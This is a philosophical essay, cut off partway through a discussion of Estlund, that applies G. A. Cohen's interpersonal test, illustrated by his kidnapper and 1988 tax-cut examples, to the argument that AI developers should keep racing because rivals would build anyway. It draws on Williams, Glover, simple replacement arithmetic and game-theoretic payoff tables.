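# The interpersonal test and the argument that others will build it anyway

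## The argument that others will build it anyway

People use the race argument to defend building dangerous artificial intelligence quickly. They say we should keep building because, if we stopped, rivals would build it anyway, and with less care. Company heads, officials and engineers have made versions of this argument about AI. Earlier generations made it about chemical weapons, arms exports and the atomic bomb.

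People who use the argument often agree with their critics about the danger. Katja Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022. She wrote in Time in 2023 that nearly half of them saw at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. She added that some people nonetheless worry that if "we" do not sprint forward, someone less responsible will.

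The political philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed a test that bears on arguments of this kind, though nobody seems to have applied it to AI racing in print. An argument passes his interpersonal test if it could justify a policy no matter which member of society says it to which other. His main example is a kidnapper who tells the parents that they should pay. Because the test is about who is speaking, it helps to first consider the race argument apart from any particular speaker, and considered that way it can be perfectly good.

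### The argument in three lines

Written out, the argument is short:

1. The technology should arrive as safely as possible.
2. If we stop, our rivals will go on.
3. So we should keep building.

Line 1 is a normative premise, a claim about what ought to happen. Line 2 is the rival premise, a prediction about what other people will do. The wording is a reconstruction. Speakers usually leave line 1 unsaid, since hardly anyone would deny it, and argue mainly for line 2.

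As it stands, line 3 does not follow. If our rivals were as careful as we are, our stopping would not reduce safety and may improve it, because fewer people would be building. People who make the argument therefore add that the rivals are less careful. In Grace's version, a safer laboratory pauses and a more reckless one ends up controlling the future, such as one in China that does not try to avoid substantial risks.

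Now suppose that the speaker builds nothing. A civil servant in Uruguay, which has no competing laboratory, has to advise her minister whether to welcome the closure of the most careful American developer. She believes that other developers, which test their systems less, would take over its customers and engineers. She concludes that the closure would make the technology more dangerous and advises the minister to hope that the developer stays in business. If she has her facts right, her argument is sound. She can take the other developers' conduct as given because she has no way of changing it. She can also consistently think that they are behaving badly and ought to stop.

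### An employee, a company, a state

Most people who use the argument say "we", which can refer to different groups. Grace noticed that it usually means researchers in the West, and sometimes those at one laboratory or company. The speaker is usually an employee, a company or a state, and each has different rivals.

An engineer who joins a laboratory she thinks is dangerous may say that the job would otherwise go to another applicant who worries less. Philosophers call this issue replaceability. MacAskill (2014) argued that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration, and that it is often the dominant one in choosing a career. On that view, what would happen if the engineer turned the job down is a proper moral question, whatever the answer.

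When a company makes this argument, it claims that a careful firm must stay at the front because a careless one would otherwise take its place.

The state's version is more elaborate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstructed it in order to attack it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every area of thought. They found four assumptions behind the case for racing:

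- someone can build AGI soon;
- a state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination;
- national security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage;
- some other actor is racing already or is likely to.

The last of these serves as the rival premise. Line 1 is different, however, because the argument they examine rests on national self-interest rather than safe arrival for everyone. They point out that a moral version would also have to assume that victory for this particular state would be much better for the world. The civil servant in Uruguay could accept an argument from safe arrival, but she has no reason to accept one from American or Chinese advantage unless someone supplies that assumption.

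States made the argument long before AI. On 25 July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, defended arms exports by saying that otherwise "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short critique of the remark, replied that even moral theories which judge acts by their consequences cannot justify this kind of reasoning. According to Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, the physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb between 1935 and 1942 because he was worried about the Nazis and expected German scientists to work on one. Taken alone, Blair's remark means that stopping would make no difference, whereas Szilard thought that leaving the work to others would make things much worse. Only a claim like Szilard's can give someone who cares about safety a positive reason to build, because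 the claim that stopping makes no difference at best removes a reason to stop.

### When someone keener would take the job

The philosopher Bernard Williams turned the employee's version into a story. In his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*, George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that a refusal will not make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the post would go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. The older chemist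 made the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

George's case is about as favorable to the race argument as a case could be, because someone is certain to replace him, the replacement is worse, and his family gains as well. Williams thought that utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever brings about the most welfare overall, implies that George should take the job and that this is obviously right. He argued that a utilitarian can't avoid this conclusion by counting how miserable George would be in the laboratory. By utilitarian standards it is irrational to feel bad about doing the best thing available, so the feeling should count for little or nothing. A utilitarian also can't appeal to George's influence on others, since he holds no public position and his example wouldn't spread.

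Williams accepted the calculation but objected to how utilitarians use it. He held that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for other people's. George's opposition to chemical warfare may be one of the commitments on which he has built his life, and Williams thought it absurd to demand that he set it aside because other people's projects have tipped the calculation against it. He concluded that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case. He was less sure about another case, in which a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right in that case, though not obviously.

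How much of this carries over to AI depends on who is speaking. An engineer with a job offer is in roughly George's position. A company can less easily appeal to integrity in Williams's sense, which concerns a person's relation to his own deepest convictions. Williams's remark about example does not carry over at all, since competitors, regulators and job applicants all watch what a leading developer does.

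Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. He opens with British arms sales to South Africa and a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons while admitting that it would be better if his country did no such research. If "someone else will do it" excuses these, Glover observed, it is hard to find a wicked act that it would not excuse, since someone is always willing to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen. Most people refuse to take the excuse seriously in such cases. Glover still thought it very difficult to refute, especially for anyone who decides what to do by its consequences, and he found several familiar refutations inadequate.

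One of them is the question "what if everyone did that?". Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argued that a consequentialist has to describe the act in full, including the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if this one refused. The question then has the same answer as "what happens if I do it?". Cruder versions leave out how others will behave, and following them can be disastrous. A state in a balance of terror might conclude that it should disarm, and it could be annihilated if no other state did the same. Glover also did not accept Williams's emphasis on integrity. He discussed it as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that the lie may come into the world but not through me, and he complained that people who follow it keep their own hands clean while others are likely to suffer as a result.

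Glover did accept an appeal to side effects. A scientist who refuses the job might do useful research elsewhere, whereas the person who takes it instead may never have cared whether his work was useful. A refusal on principle can shift colleagues' opinions a little, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job meaning to work slowly, he has to keep up a deception for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover did not think that side effects always settle the matter. They may not be enough to make taking the job wrong if the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospects, which is very nearly George's situation. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a handout for an ethics course, summarizes his view that an act that would truly make no difference is not wrong, but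 that effects people overlook are often enough to show that an act is wrong.

Glover also answered the objection that one person's share of harmful work is too small to count. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is one of two thousand working on a dangerous system is responsible for her share of the danger. Whether someone else would have done her part is a separate question.

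### How much would rivals replace?

Williams could stipulate that the keener man gets the job, but nobody can stipulate what an AI laboratory's rivals would do. Once that forecast is uncertain, the premise "our rivals will go on" is too coarse, because the conclusion depends on how much of the laboratory's work they would take over, not only on whether they continue.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a laboratory's work adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe. If it leaves, rivals replace 80% of that work, because its customers, staff and investors move to them, and they run 1.5 times the risk on each unit of work. The extra work by rivals then adds

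0.8 × 1.5 × 5 = 6 points.

If the laboratory leaves, that removes 5 points and adds 6, so it makes things worse by 1 point. In this case the civil servant is right to hope that the laboratory stays.

If the rivals instead replace only half of the work, they add 0.5 × 1.5 × 5 = 3.75 points, and leaving makes the world safer by 1.25 points. The rivals are still building and are still the reckless ones, which are the two facts speakers usually cite, but the conclusion has reversed. If the rivals replace none of the work and carry on exactly as they would have anyway, the premise about rivals is still true, and leaving removes all 5 points.

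In general, if rivals replace a share *r* of the work at *m* times the risk per unit, leaving makes things worse when *r* × *m* is greater than 1. With *m* at 1.5, the break-even share is 1/1.5, or two thirds. The laboratory's own 5 points cancel out, so they affect how much is at stake but not which choice is better. If the rivals were twice as dangerous per unit, the break-even share would be half, and if they were only a tenth more dangerous, it would be about 91%. If they were as careful as the laboratory, leaving would make things worse only if they did more work than the laboratory would have done.

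Glover's side effects should be included in the same calculation. If the people who leave turn to safety research, and this lowers the risk by 1 point, the case with 80% replacement comes out exactly even. In these terms, George's case has *r* fixed at 100% and *m* above 1, which is why it looks so favourable to the older chemist's argument. For a real laboratory, both figures are guesses, usually made by people with a stake in the answer.

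A defender of racing might object that whoever builds AGI first settles the outcome. If one developer drops out, another will fully take its place, so staying is justified if the rival would be even slightly more careless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first would settle the outcome. They argue that a decisive advantage may require a large lead, which is hard to keep when well-resourced states can steal the models. Even if being first is decisive, the date still matters, because a rival that needs another year gives everyone another year to prepare. Some defenders of racing answer that safety researchers need highly capable systems to study, so delaying those systems also delays the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the supporting arguments for racing that they have to answer. If this argument is right, the extra year is worth less than it seems,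 but it still has some value unless safety work stops altogether when capabilities stall.

### Two games

Rivals also make choices, and these may depend on what we do, though the discussion so far has treated their behavior as fixed. Game theorists describe such situations by asking what each party prefers given the other's choice, and two of their standard games come up often in discussions of racing.

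In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each party does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather both stop than both race. In an **assurance game**, each party prefers to stop if the other stops, and to race if the other races. Confidence that the other will stop is therefore enough for each party to stop in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a party would race even if it were sure its rival would stop.

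Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise the payoffs. They lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. The table shows one party's payoffs. Only the order of the numbers within a row matters, and the last row is invented for comparison.

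| Version | Both stop | I race alone | Both race | I stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, as in the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Revised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude from the revised numbers that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the other side does. That is correct if "best" means strictly better. But on these numbers a party never does worse by racing than by stopping. The two have the same payoff when the other side stops, and racing has the higher payoff when the other side races. If the payoff for racing alone were even slightly lower, the parties would be in an assurance game.

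A self-interested party in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rivals stopped, so the rival premise doesn't affect its decision. In an assurance game, the decision depends on that premise. A chief executive who says that her company builds only because others will is therefore describing an assurance game, whether or not she means to, and implying that she would stop if they did.

The premise that a rival will build anyway may give no support to building. Grace pointed out that in an ordinary arms race one side could in theory get ahead and win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. If that outcome is likely enough when both sides race, racing can be worse for each of them than losing to the other, and then stopping is better even if the rival is certain to go on. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get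 across by stepping carefully. One person sees that the ice may break if he runs, but he thinks that Bob might run, and "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". The race argument considers only building and stopping, but Grace added that people in this situation can also talk, make commitments and check that others keep them, or ask governments to regulate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, a situation they think is unrealistic. But people who use the race argument usually claim to be in that situation, and Williams wrote it into George's story. George hears the argument from an older colleague, who is neither the keen young rival nor the man who has to decide, and nothing in the story gives us reason to suspect him.

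Jim's story is different in this respect. A bystander could truthfully warn Jim that if he refuses, twenty people will die. But if the captain responded to the refusal by saying "you leave me with no alternative", then, according to Smart and Williams, "he would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". Both the bystander and the captain would be making the same accurate forecast, but the captain's own orders would make it come true. The civil servant in Uruguay is in the bystander's position. Most of the people who use the race argument run laboratories, work in them or govern the countries that host them, and each is one of the rivals that someone else cites when making the argument. This raises the question of whether the argument keeps its force when a racer makes it.

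## Cohen's interpersonal test and the kidnapper

Whether a sound argument works can depend on who makes it and who hears it. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) gives some everyday examples. A bystander can excuse a Californian who turns right at a red light in another state by pointing out that the driver does not know the rules are different there. The driver cannot offer that excuse at the time, since he would have to know the rule to mention it. Someone whose car is at the garage can complain to a friend about the hours he now spends on buses, but the same complaint sounds feeble to a fellow passenger who has no car.

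Cohen was mainly interested in cases where the speaker's own choices, alone or together with other people's, make a premise of his argument true. We can ask any speaker to show that his premises are true. We can also ask this speaker why he has made the premise true, and he may have no good answer.

Cohen, a socialist who taught at Oxford, gave the lectures at Stanford in May 1991 to criticize a common defence of economic inequality. They later became the first chapter of his book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Bertram (2009), in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*, described that chapter as essentially a reprint. Before turning to inequality, Cohen set out a simpler case.

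### One argument, two speakers

A kidnapper has taken a child and will free it only for money. A friend of the family might put the case for paying like this:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will give the child back only if the parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay him.

There are reasons on the other side. Paying may encourage more kidnapping, and it means giving in to a vile threat. Cohen thought that paying is nevertheless often justified because so much is at stake, and he left the complications out. Now the kidnapper makes the argument to the parents himself:

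1. Children should be with their parents.
2. I will give your child back only if you pay me.
3. So you should pay me.

The principle in line 1 and the prediction in line 2 are the same as when the friend made the argument, and the conclusion follows just as well. The parents have as much reason to pay. Yet only the kidnapper disgraces himself by making the argument. According to Cohen, this is because he deliberately brings about the fact he appeals to, and doing so is morally vile.

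Making one's own premise true is not a fault in itself, but the speaker then owes an explanation for doing so. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that operations should be safe, that she will operate tomorrow only if he eats nothing tonight, and that he should therefore eat nothing. Her own decision makes her second premise true, just as the kidnapper's does. But if the patient asks why she would refuse to operate, she can tell him that an anaesthetic is dangerous on a full stomach. The kidnapper has no explanation that the parents could accept.

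The kidnapper's main wrong is the kidnapping, and voicing his argument may even help the parents. Cohen pointed out that they may learn from him for the first time how to get their child back, and he imagined a scatterbrained kidnapper who suddenly remembers that he has forgotten to tell them. Cohen still held that the kidnapper should be ashamed to voice the argument, because he makes its premise true. Vrousalis (2012), in *Jazz Bands, Camping Trips and Decommodification*, called making the premise true and voicing the argument "makings" and "voicings". He noted that Cohen did not make clear whether the voicing could be bad if the making were not. In the kidnapper's case, the wrong starts with the making. Imagining him as the speaker is useful because it draws attention to the person who has to account for the premise.

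In Williams's story about Jim, the bystander is in the friend's position and the captain is in the kidnapper's.

### Three definitions

Most arguments for a policy include a prediction about how people will behave if it is adopted or rejected. Such an argument can be convincing even if the behaviour is indefensible. Cohen therefore distinguished an ordinary justification from a **comprehensive justification**, which a policy has only if the behaviour its supporters predict is itself justified. Penal policies meant to reduce crime do not have one, because they rest on the prediction that some people will commit crimes. Cohen accepted this result. The policies may still be right, but the need for them shows that something is wrong with the society.

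More generally, Cohen said that the argument "We should do A because they will do B" may justify our doing A, but does not do so comprehensively if they are not justified in doing B, or if we set aside whether they are.

The race argument has this form. A is that we continue to build, and B is that our rivals go on if we stop. Cohen did not discuss such races, but his definition applies to them. Even if the race argument gives a laboratory a good reason to stay in business, it comprehensively justifies staying only if the rivals are justified in going on. The civil servant in Uruguay thought that the other developers were behaving badly and ought to stop. So by her own account, her advice was justified, but not comprehensively.

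The **interpersonal test** is a way to find out whether an argument provides a comprehensive justification for a policy. An argument passes only if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other. To apply the test, we pick someone whose behaviour the argument predicts and imagine them presenting it, usually to someone who will bear the consequences. If the listener could demand a justification that the speaker is unable to give, the argument fails as a comprehensive justification, even if it works when somebody else presents it.

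Arguments could fail the test for other reasons, such as tactlessness, but Cohen considered only failures of this kind. He also insisted that the test applies to the argument. We imagine someone presenting the argument because this brings out a question about it that is easy to miss when it refers to everyone as "they". How much blame the speaker deserves is a separate question, which Cohen said was not his main interest.

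A **justificatory community** is a group of people who accept a norm of comprehensive justification. Under this norm, if an argument for a policy depends on what some of them will do, the others may properly ask them to justify doing it. People can break the norm now and then without ending the community, just as friends sometimes treat each other badly and remain friends. An argument meets the community's standard only if it passes the interpersonal test. Vrousalis stressed that passing is necessary for justificatory community but not sufficient.

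Cohen illustrated the idea with an example from Harold Wilson's time as prime minister. Supporters of some British economic policies justified them by saying that the "gnomes of Zurich", international bankers, would punish the country if it adopted different ones. People might have thought the bankers should behave differently, but they would not have expected a British government to call on them to do so. The bankers were foreigners to be placated, whereas fellow citizens who made the same sort of demand would have had to explain themselves. Cohen took the same view of Soviet generals who warned Lithuania's independence movement that they would use force, provided the generals brushed aside the question of why.

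People who refuse to explain themselves might still be able to do so, so their refusal doesn't necessarily make the argument fail. But if they refuse because they think they owe the questioner nothing, they have placed themselves outside the community on that issue. Cohen compared them to Martians, whose behaviour we would be wise to predict and prepare for but would not expect to discuss with them.

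The test does not settle who ought to belong to a justificatory community. Someone who sees no reason why rich and poor should form one may find a failed test uninteresting. If all human beings should form one, as others may think, then arguments that rich countries put to poor ones also have to pass. Cohen did not argue for any particular boundaries. He claimed that if someone defends a policy with an argument that fails the test, they are in effect treating the people the argument is about as lacking community with one another in that respect.

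### The tax cut of 1988

Applying the test to the kidnapper is a roundabout way of proving something obvious. Cohen's real target was an argument that sounds respectable. In the Budget of 15 March 1988 Nigel Lawson, the British chancellor of the exchequer, cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. According to Hansard's *Income Tax*, part of the official record of Parliament, he told MPs that excessive rates destroy enterprise, encourage tax avoidance, "drive talent to more hospitable shores overseas" and, over time, bring in less revenue. Three days later, in *Mr Major's Speech on Taxation*, his fellow minister Major (1988) defended the Budget against the charge that it helped only the very rich. He said that without such incentives there would be fewer jobs and lower living standards for everyone.

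Cohen restated the case against reversing the cut as a short argument:

1. Economic inequality is justified when it makes the worst-off people materially better off.
2. When the top rate is 40%, talented rich people produce more than they do when it is 60%, and the worst-off people are better off as a result.
3. So the government should not put the top rate back up to 60%.

Line 1 comes from the difference principle of John Rawls, the American political philosopher, which allows social and economic inequalities if they benefit the people at the bottom. Cohen accepted the principle himself, so he could not simply dismiss the argument. He explained in a later lecture, *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, that "talented" covers anyone who can command a high salary and vary how much he produces according to the pay, whether he got there by ability, luck or cunning.

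Cohen did not dispute line 2 either. He wanted to show that the argument has a fault even if line 2 is true. The government had little evidence available for line 2. When the Treasury minister Norman Lamont was asked in Parliament later that year about the incentive effects of the cut, he replied that income tax receipts were up 5% in the first seven months of the financial year, but he also admitted that it was not possible to isolate the effects of the Budget (Hansard, *Taxation Incentives*).

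To find it, he imagined highly paid managers and professionals making the argument to poorly paid workers, unemployed people and people who depend on welfare. They say that policy should improve the lot of whoever is worst off, which here means their listeners. They add that if the tax goes up, they will work less hard and their listeners will suffer for it, so the tax should stay down. Cohen had a poor person ask them what justifies their intention to work less, since they would still be much better off than the poor if they worked just as hard with a 60% tax.

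Some invented figures show why the question is hard. A barrister earns £100,000 a year, and for simplicity the top rate applies to all of it. If the rate rises to 60%, she will cut her work, and therefore her earnings, by 40%. A cleaner in her building takes home £7,000.

| Package | Tax the barrister pays | What she keeps | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full work at 40% | £40,000 | £60,000 | 1st |
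| Reduced work at 60% | £36,000 | £24,000 | 2nd |
| Full work at 60% | £60,000 | £40,000 | 3rd |

If the only choice is between the first two rows, the cleaner should favour the lower rate, because it raises £4,000 more for public services. That is the incentive argument, and on these figures it is sound. The third row is better still for the cleaner, since it raises £60,000 and leaves the barrister with more than five times the cleaner's income. Nothing rules it out except the barrister's own preference for the second row. (The argument also needs her to cut her work by a lot. If she cut it by less than a third, the higher rate would still raise more.)

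She cannot reply that her high reward is necessary to help people like the cleaner. It is necessary only because she would otherwise work less, and the cleaner has asked her to justify that choice. In *Justice Incentives and Selfishness* Cohen distinguished inequalities that are necessary whatever anyone chooses from those that are necessary only because talented people would decide to produce less without them. The rich can defend the first kind by citing the difference principle, but citing it does not explain why they create the second.

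Line 2 describes what rich people do as a class, so no single barrister makes it true. Cohen answered that the same holds for each member of a large band of kidnappers, and that this does not excuse them.

### Choices presented as facts

The incentive argument gives the poor a reason to accept the lower tax because they can't control what the rich intend to do and can take it as given. The rich, Cohen wrote, "cannot treat their own choices as objective data". They therefore need a justification for imposing the inequality, while the poor need only a reason to put up with it.

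Cohen illustrated this with two replies to a poor person who complains that the rich should not demand so much. A third party can reasonably reply that this has nothing to do with him and that the rich do in fact demand it. The same reply makes no sense from a rich person, because he is one of the people demanding it.

People who make this mistake seldom state it so plainly. Cohen described a rich man who sits in his living room and explains, with a sociologist's detachment, why the poor should vote against higher taxes. He leaves out that he is one of the rich people whose behaviour he is describing. This is easy to do because his decision is hard to notice among millions like it, and the practice has come to seem like a fact of nature. A kidnapper who apologised and said it was simply a fact that he would not release the child without the money would be mad or joking. British academics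 spoke like the rich man when they argued for higher pay by warning that "academics", rather than "we", would go abroad. Cohen did not examine the wording of the Budget speech, but Lawson's remark about talent also describes tax rates as driving talented people overseas, without mentioning that those people decide to leave.

The confusion also shows when the speakers change places. Suppose a poor person calmly tells a group of rich people that they will work less when the tax rises. Some of them may object that they would at least like to try not to. It is unsettling to hear someone predict your conduct as if you had no say in it. If the poor person insists that the rich will never keep to that resolution, then in Cohen's view he is giving up on community with them, on their capacity to choose, or on both.

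The poor also don't have to go along with the proposal, even when it would benefit them. Cohen thought it could be rational for them to vote for the higher tax, for the same sort of reason that low-paid workers stay on strike after striking has stopped benefiting them. The rich could act differently, so anger and a refusal to cooperate are among the reasonable responses to them, whereas it would be silly to be angry with a mountain and refuse to walk around it.

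### Answers the rich could give

Cohen did not think that everyone who makes such a premise true is in the wrong. He considered several replies to the poor person's question and accepted some of them.

The rich might say that they are unable to work as hard under a 60% tax. If so, they would not be making the premise true in the relevant sense, because they could not make it false by choosing differently. Vrousalis summed this up as the difference between "can't" and "won't". The rich might say that demanding work is impossible without expensive relaxation. Cohen allowed that this might be true of some executives, but he thought they could pay for whatever they strictly needed out of their after-tax income. They might instead say that they need the prospect of a large reward to keep them going, much as a trainer gives a dog a biscuit so that the trick will work next time. Cohen thought there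 was little truth in this. When taxes rise, people seem to choose to take longer holidays, go home at five instead of six or not pursue one more order.

Cohen conceded that pay which seems too low can sap a person's energy more or less against his will, but he put this down to habit and to the belief that one is entitled to more. Habits can change, and a speaker who has chosen not to claim any entitlement cannot then blame his inability to work on a belief that he has one. This is the least secure part of Cohen's case. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who commented on the lectures, pointed out that people cannot summon some motives at will. A runner, for example, may need competition to achieve his fastest times. Cohen replied that such a runner wants to excel, which is not the same as wanting money. But he accepted that he had not proved that people in general could work as well without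 large rewards.

A better reply is that the work is a special burden. An overworked surgeon might lead a miserable life if high pay did not make up for her hours. Cohen thought she would be justified in refusing to work as hard for less. He thought her higher pay makes things more equal overall, since we have to count what people do for their money as well as how much they get. Bertram gave the example of a diver on a North Sea oil rig who earns more than his cousin ashore. The barrister could use this reply only if full work at 60% would leave her worse off than other people, and Cohen believed that few of the rich could truthfully say so. He thought most of them have more satisfying jobs than ordinary people as well as more money.

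In another case the rich are bluffing. They say they will work less if the tax rises, but they like their work or their money too much to do it. In the table, such a barrister would rank full work at 60% second and reduced work last. Her argument then fails because its factual premise is false, so there is no need to ask who makes it true. Speakers who are not bluffing may not be threatening anyone either. Some philosophers say that a person is merely warning you if he would do the thing anyway and is not using it as leverage. Cohen showed that this distinction does little to excuse the speaker. He imagined a kidnapper who is fond of children and would really prefer to keep the child if nobody pays, and who would therefore count as only giving a warning.

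The rich could also claim desert or entitlement, saying that they have earned their pay by their contribution, or that they own their labour and may ask any price for it. Cohen rejected such claims, but he said that his objection lapses once someone makes them, because it applies only to what he called the naked use of the incentive argument, where the benefit to the poor is the whole justification. Many people who use the argument like it because it avoids controversial claims about what anyone deserves. Adding such a claim would give them an answer to the poor person, but they would then have to defend it.

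Cohen treated three further replies more briefly. A rich person may say that he would work just as hard at 60%. He can then make the argument without difficulty, because he is no longer one of the people it describes. Or the rich may say that everyone has a right to pursue his own interests to some reasonable extent, even if this leaves badly off people somewhat worse off. Cohen took this idea from Scheffler and did not deny it, but he doubted that so modest a right could justify the contrast between luxury and want in Britain at the time. He was less impressed by the reply that the poor would do the same if they were rich. Perhaps they would, but a slave need not be moved when his master says that anyone born into a slaveholding family would keep slaves.

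### Two faults in the same argument

The fault described so far is that the speaker makes a premise true and cannot justify doing so. Cohen distinguished this from a second fault, a kind of incoherence. If the rich sincerely believe that inequality has to benefit the worst-off people, they should be reluctant to do things that leave those people worse off than they need be. The more firmly they hold line 1, the less willing they should be to make line 2 true. If they acted on their belief in line 1, line 2 would be false and they would have no argument.

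Cohen found the same incoherence in the film *Ruthless People*, where kidnappers are outraged that a husband doesn't want to pay for his wife's return. He also compared the rich to a crowd who complain about dirty streets while throwing their hamburger boxes in the gutter. None of this shows that the difference principle is wrong. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, explains that the principle might well be true even though many people may be unable to say sincerely that they believe it.

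The two faults can occur separately, because incoherence depends on the wording of the normative premise. Suppose the kidnapper replaces "children should be with their parents" with "parents should pay to get kidnapped children back". He can believe that wholeheartedly while he holds a child for ransom, so he is no longer incoherent, but he still has no answer when the parents ask him to justify holding the child. Cohen noted that the rich can make the same change by starting from the premise that the poor should vote for whatever serves their own interests.

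The same holds for the race argument, though this goes beyond anything Cohen wrote. Suppose a reckless laboratory tells a careful one that the technology should arrive as safely as possible, that the reckless laboratory will carry on carelessly if the careful one stops, and that the careful one should therefore keep building. This may well give the careful laboratory a reason to keep building. But the reckless laboratory's managers have no evident justification for their carelessness, and if they believed their own first premise they would take more care. A government that starts from the premise that every state should look after its own interests avoids this incoherence because it can race consistently with that belief, though other countries can still ask it to justify racing.

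Hardly anyone who makes the race argument claims to be the reckless one. Company heads and officials who use it say that "they" will go on, referring to the reckless party in the third person, as the child's parents do when they talk about the kidnapper.

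## What failing the test proves

Suppose the reckless laboratory made the argument itself, and its managers had no answer when the careful laboratory asked them to justify going on. Their prediction would still be just as likely to come true. Something is wrong with the argument when they make it, but describing the flaw takes some care.

Cohen reasoned that if the rich cannot use the incentive argument to justify inequality, the argument cannot justify it within a community that includes them. So anyone who uses the argument, even a poor person or a visiting economist, is in effect describing a society in which rich and poor do not form a community.

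A policy can have several arguments in its favour, and Cohen said the policy itself shows a lack of community only if all of them fail the test. He also thought, though he did not defend the claim here, that a society is less democratic when it isn't a community in this sense. Its members are not making policy together if they have to fit it around things that some of them do and cannot justify to the others.

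Cohen did not discuss the race argument, but applying the test to it gives a similar result. An official who recommends building because a certain laboratory is reckless is planning around that laboratory much as she would plan around the weather. This may be wise, but her argument leaves out that the laboratory's managers could behave differently and that someone could ask them why they don't.

### Accepting the deal and refusing it

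Cohen thought the parents would be crazy to treat the kidnapper's demand as an ordinary price, however good their reasons for paying it. He imagined one of them telling the kidnapper that £5,000 is a lot of money, but less than it cost to have Sally's adenoids out. In the tax case, poor people can say that it is reasonable for them to accept what the rich propose, but they cannot tell the rich that it was a reasonable thing to propose.

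They can also turn it down. Cohen gave two reasons why refusing need not be irrational. Money is only part of how well off a person is, and her own welfare is only part of what she can sensibly care about. She may also care about her self-respect, or about not collaborating with something she thinks is unfair. If she votes for the higher tax on these grounds, she accepts the prediction about the rich but rejects the principle that any inequality is justified if it leaves her better off.

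Refusing is harder to defend in the case of racing, because the consequences fall mostly on other people. Poor people who vote for the higher tax bear much of the loss themselves, although they also impose it on poor neighbours who would have taken the deal. When a careful laboratory closes because it won't go along with a rival's recklessness, nearly all of any harm this causes falls on strangers. Glover's complaint about people who keep their own hands clean has force if rivals would take over so much of the work that closing raises the risk. Otherwise, closing makes everyone safer, and the laboratory doesn't need Cohen's reasons for refusing.

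### Does it matter who says it?

An argument with true premises and a valid inference is sound no matter who makes it. So a fault that appears only when the kidnapper makes the argument may seem to be a fault in the kidnapper.

Cohen agreed about soundness, but his point was about what a speaker can use the argument to do. The friend can use it to justify paying. The kidnapper can use it to give the parents a reason to pay, but not to justify the arrangement in which they have to pay.

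*Justice for we but not for me* compares this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" may be true of a man, and someone else can say so, but he cannot sincerely say it himself. The comparison shows how a speaker can be unable to assert something true. But it fits only the incoherence that Cohen found in some speakers. A kidnapper who rewords his first premise to avoid that incoherence no longer has Moore's problem, but he still can't explain why he is holding the child.

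A commenter on that post suggested a harder case. Someone might oppose a cut in cigarette taxes because she will smoke more if cigarettes are cheaper. Her own behaviour makes her premise true, yet her argument doesn't seem disgraceful. By Cohen's definitions it still isn't a comprehensive justification, unless she has a good reason to smoke more. But she wants a policy that restrains her smoking, whereas the kidnapper predicts his own conduct to get other people to give way to it.

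The head of a laboratory might say that her company will keep racing for as long as the law allows. She could conclude that legislators should change the law, or that they should subsidize her company so that it wins. Listeners have much more reason to ask her for a justification if she draws the second conclusion.

### Brothers, employees and citizens

Cohen did not deny that people have a modest right to pursue their own interests, which philosophers call a "prerogative." Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, argued that anyone who accepts this prerogative has to accept several more.

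If a person may favour herself, she may surely favour people she loves. She may also have moral duties that outweigh the claims of the worst off. Someone who carelessly drives over a rich neighbour's prize garden owes him repairs, even if she could spend the same hours producing free educational software. Estlund added moral concerns that are weaker than the claims of the poor but still matter. He reasoned that if self-interest can sometimes justify not meeting those claims, it would be odd to say that a moral concern never could.

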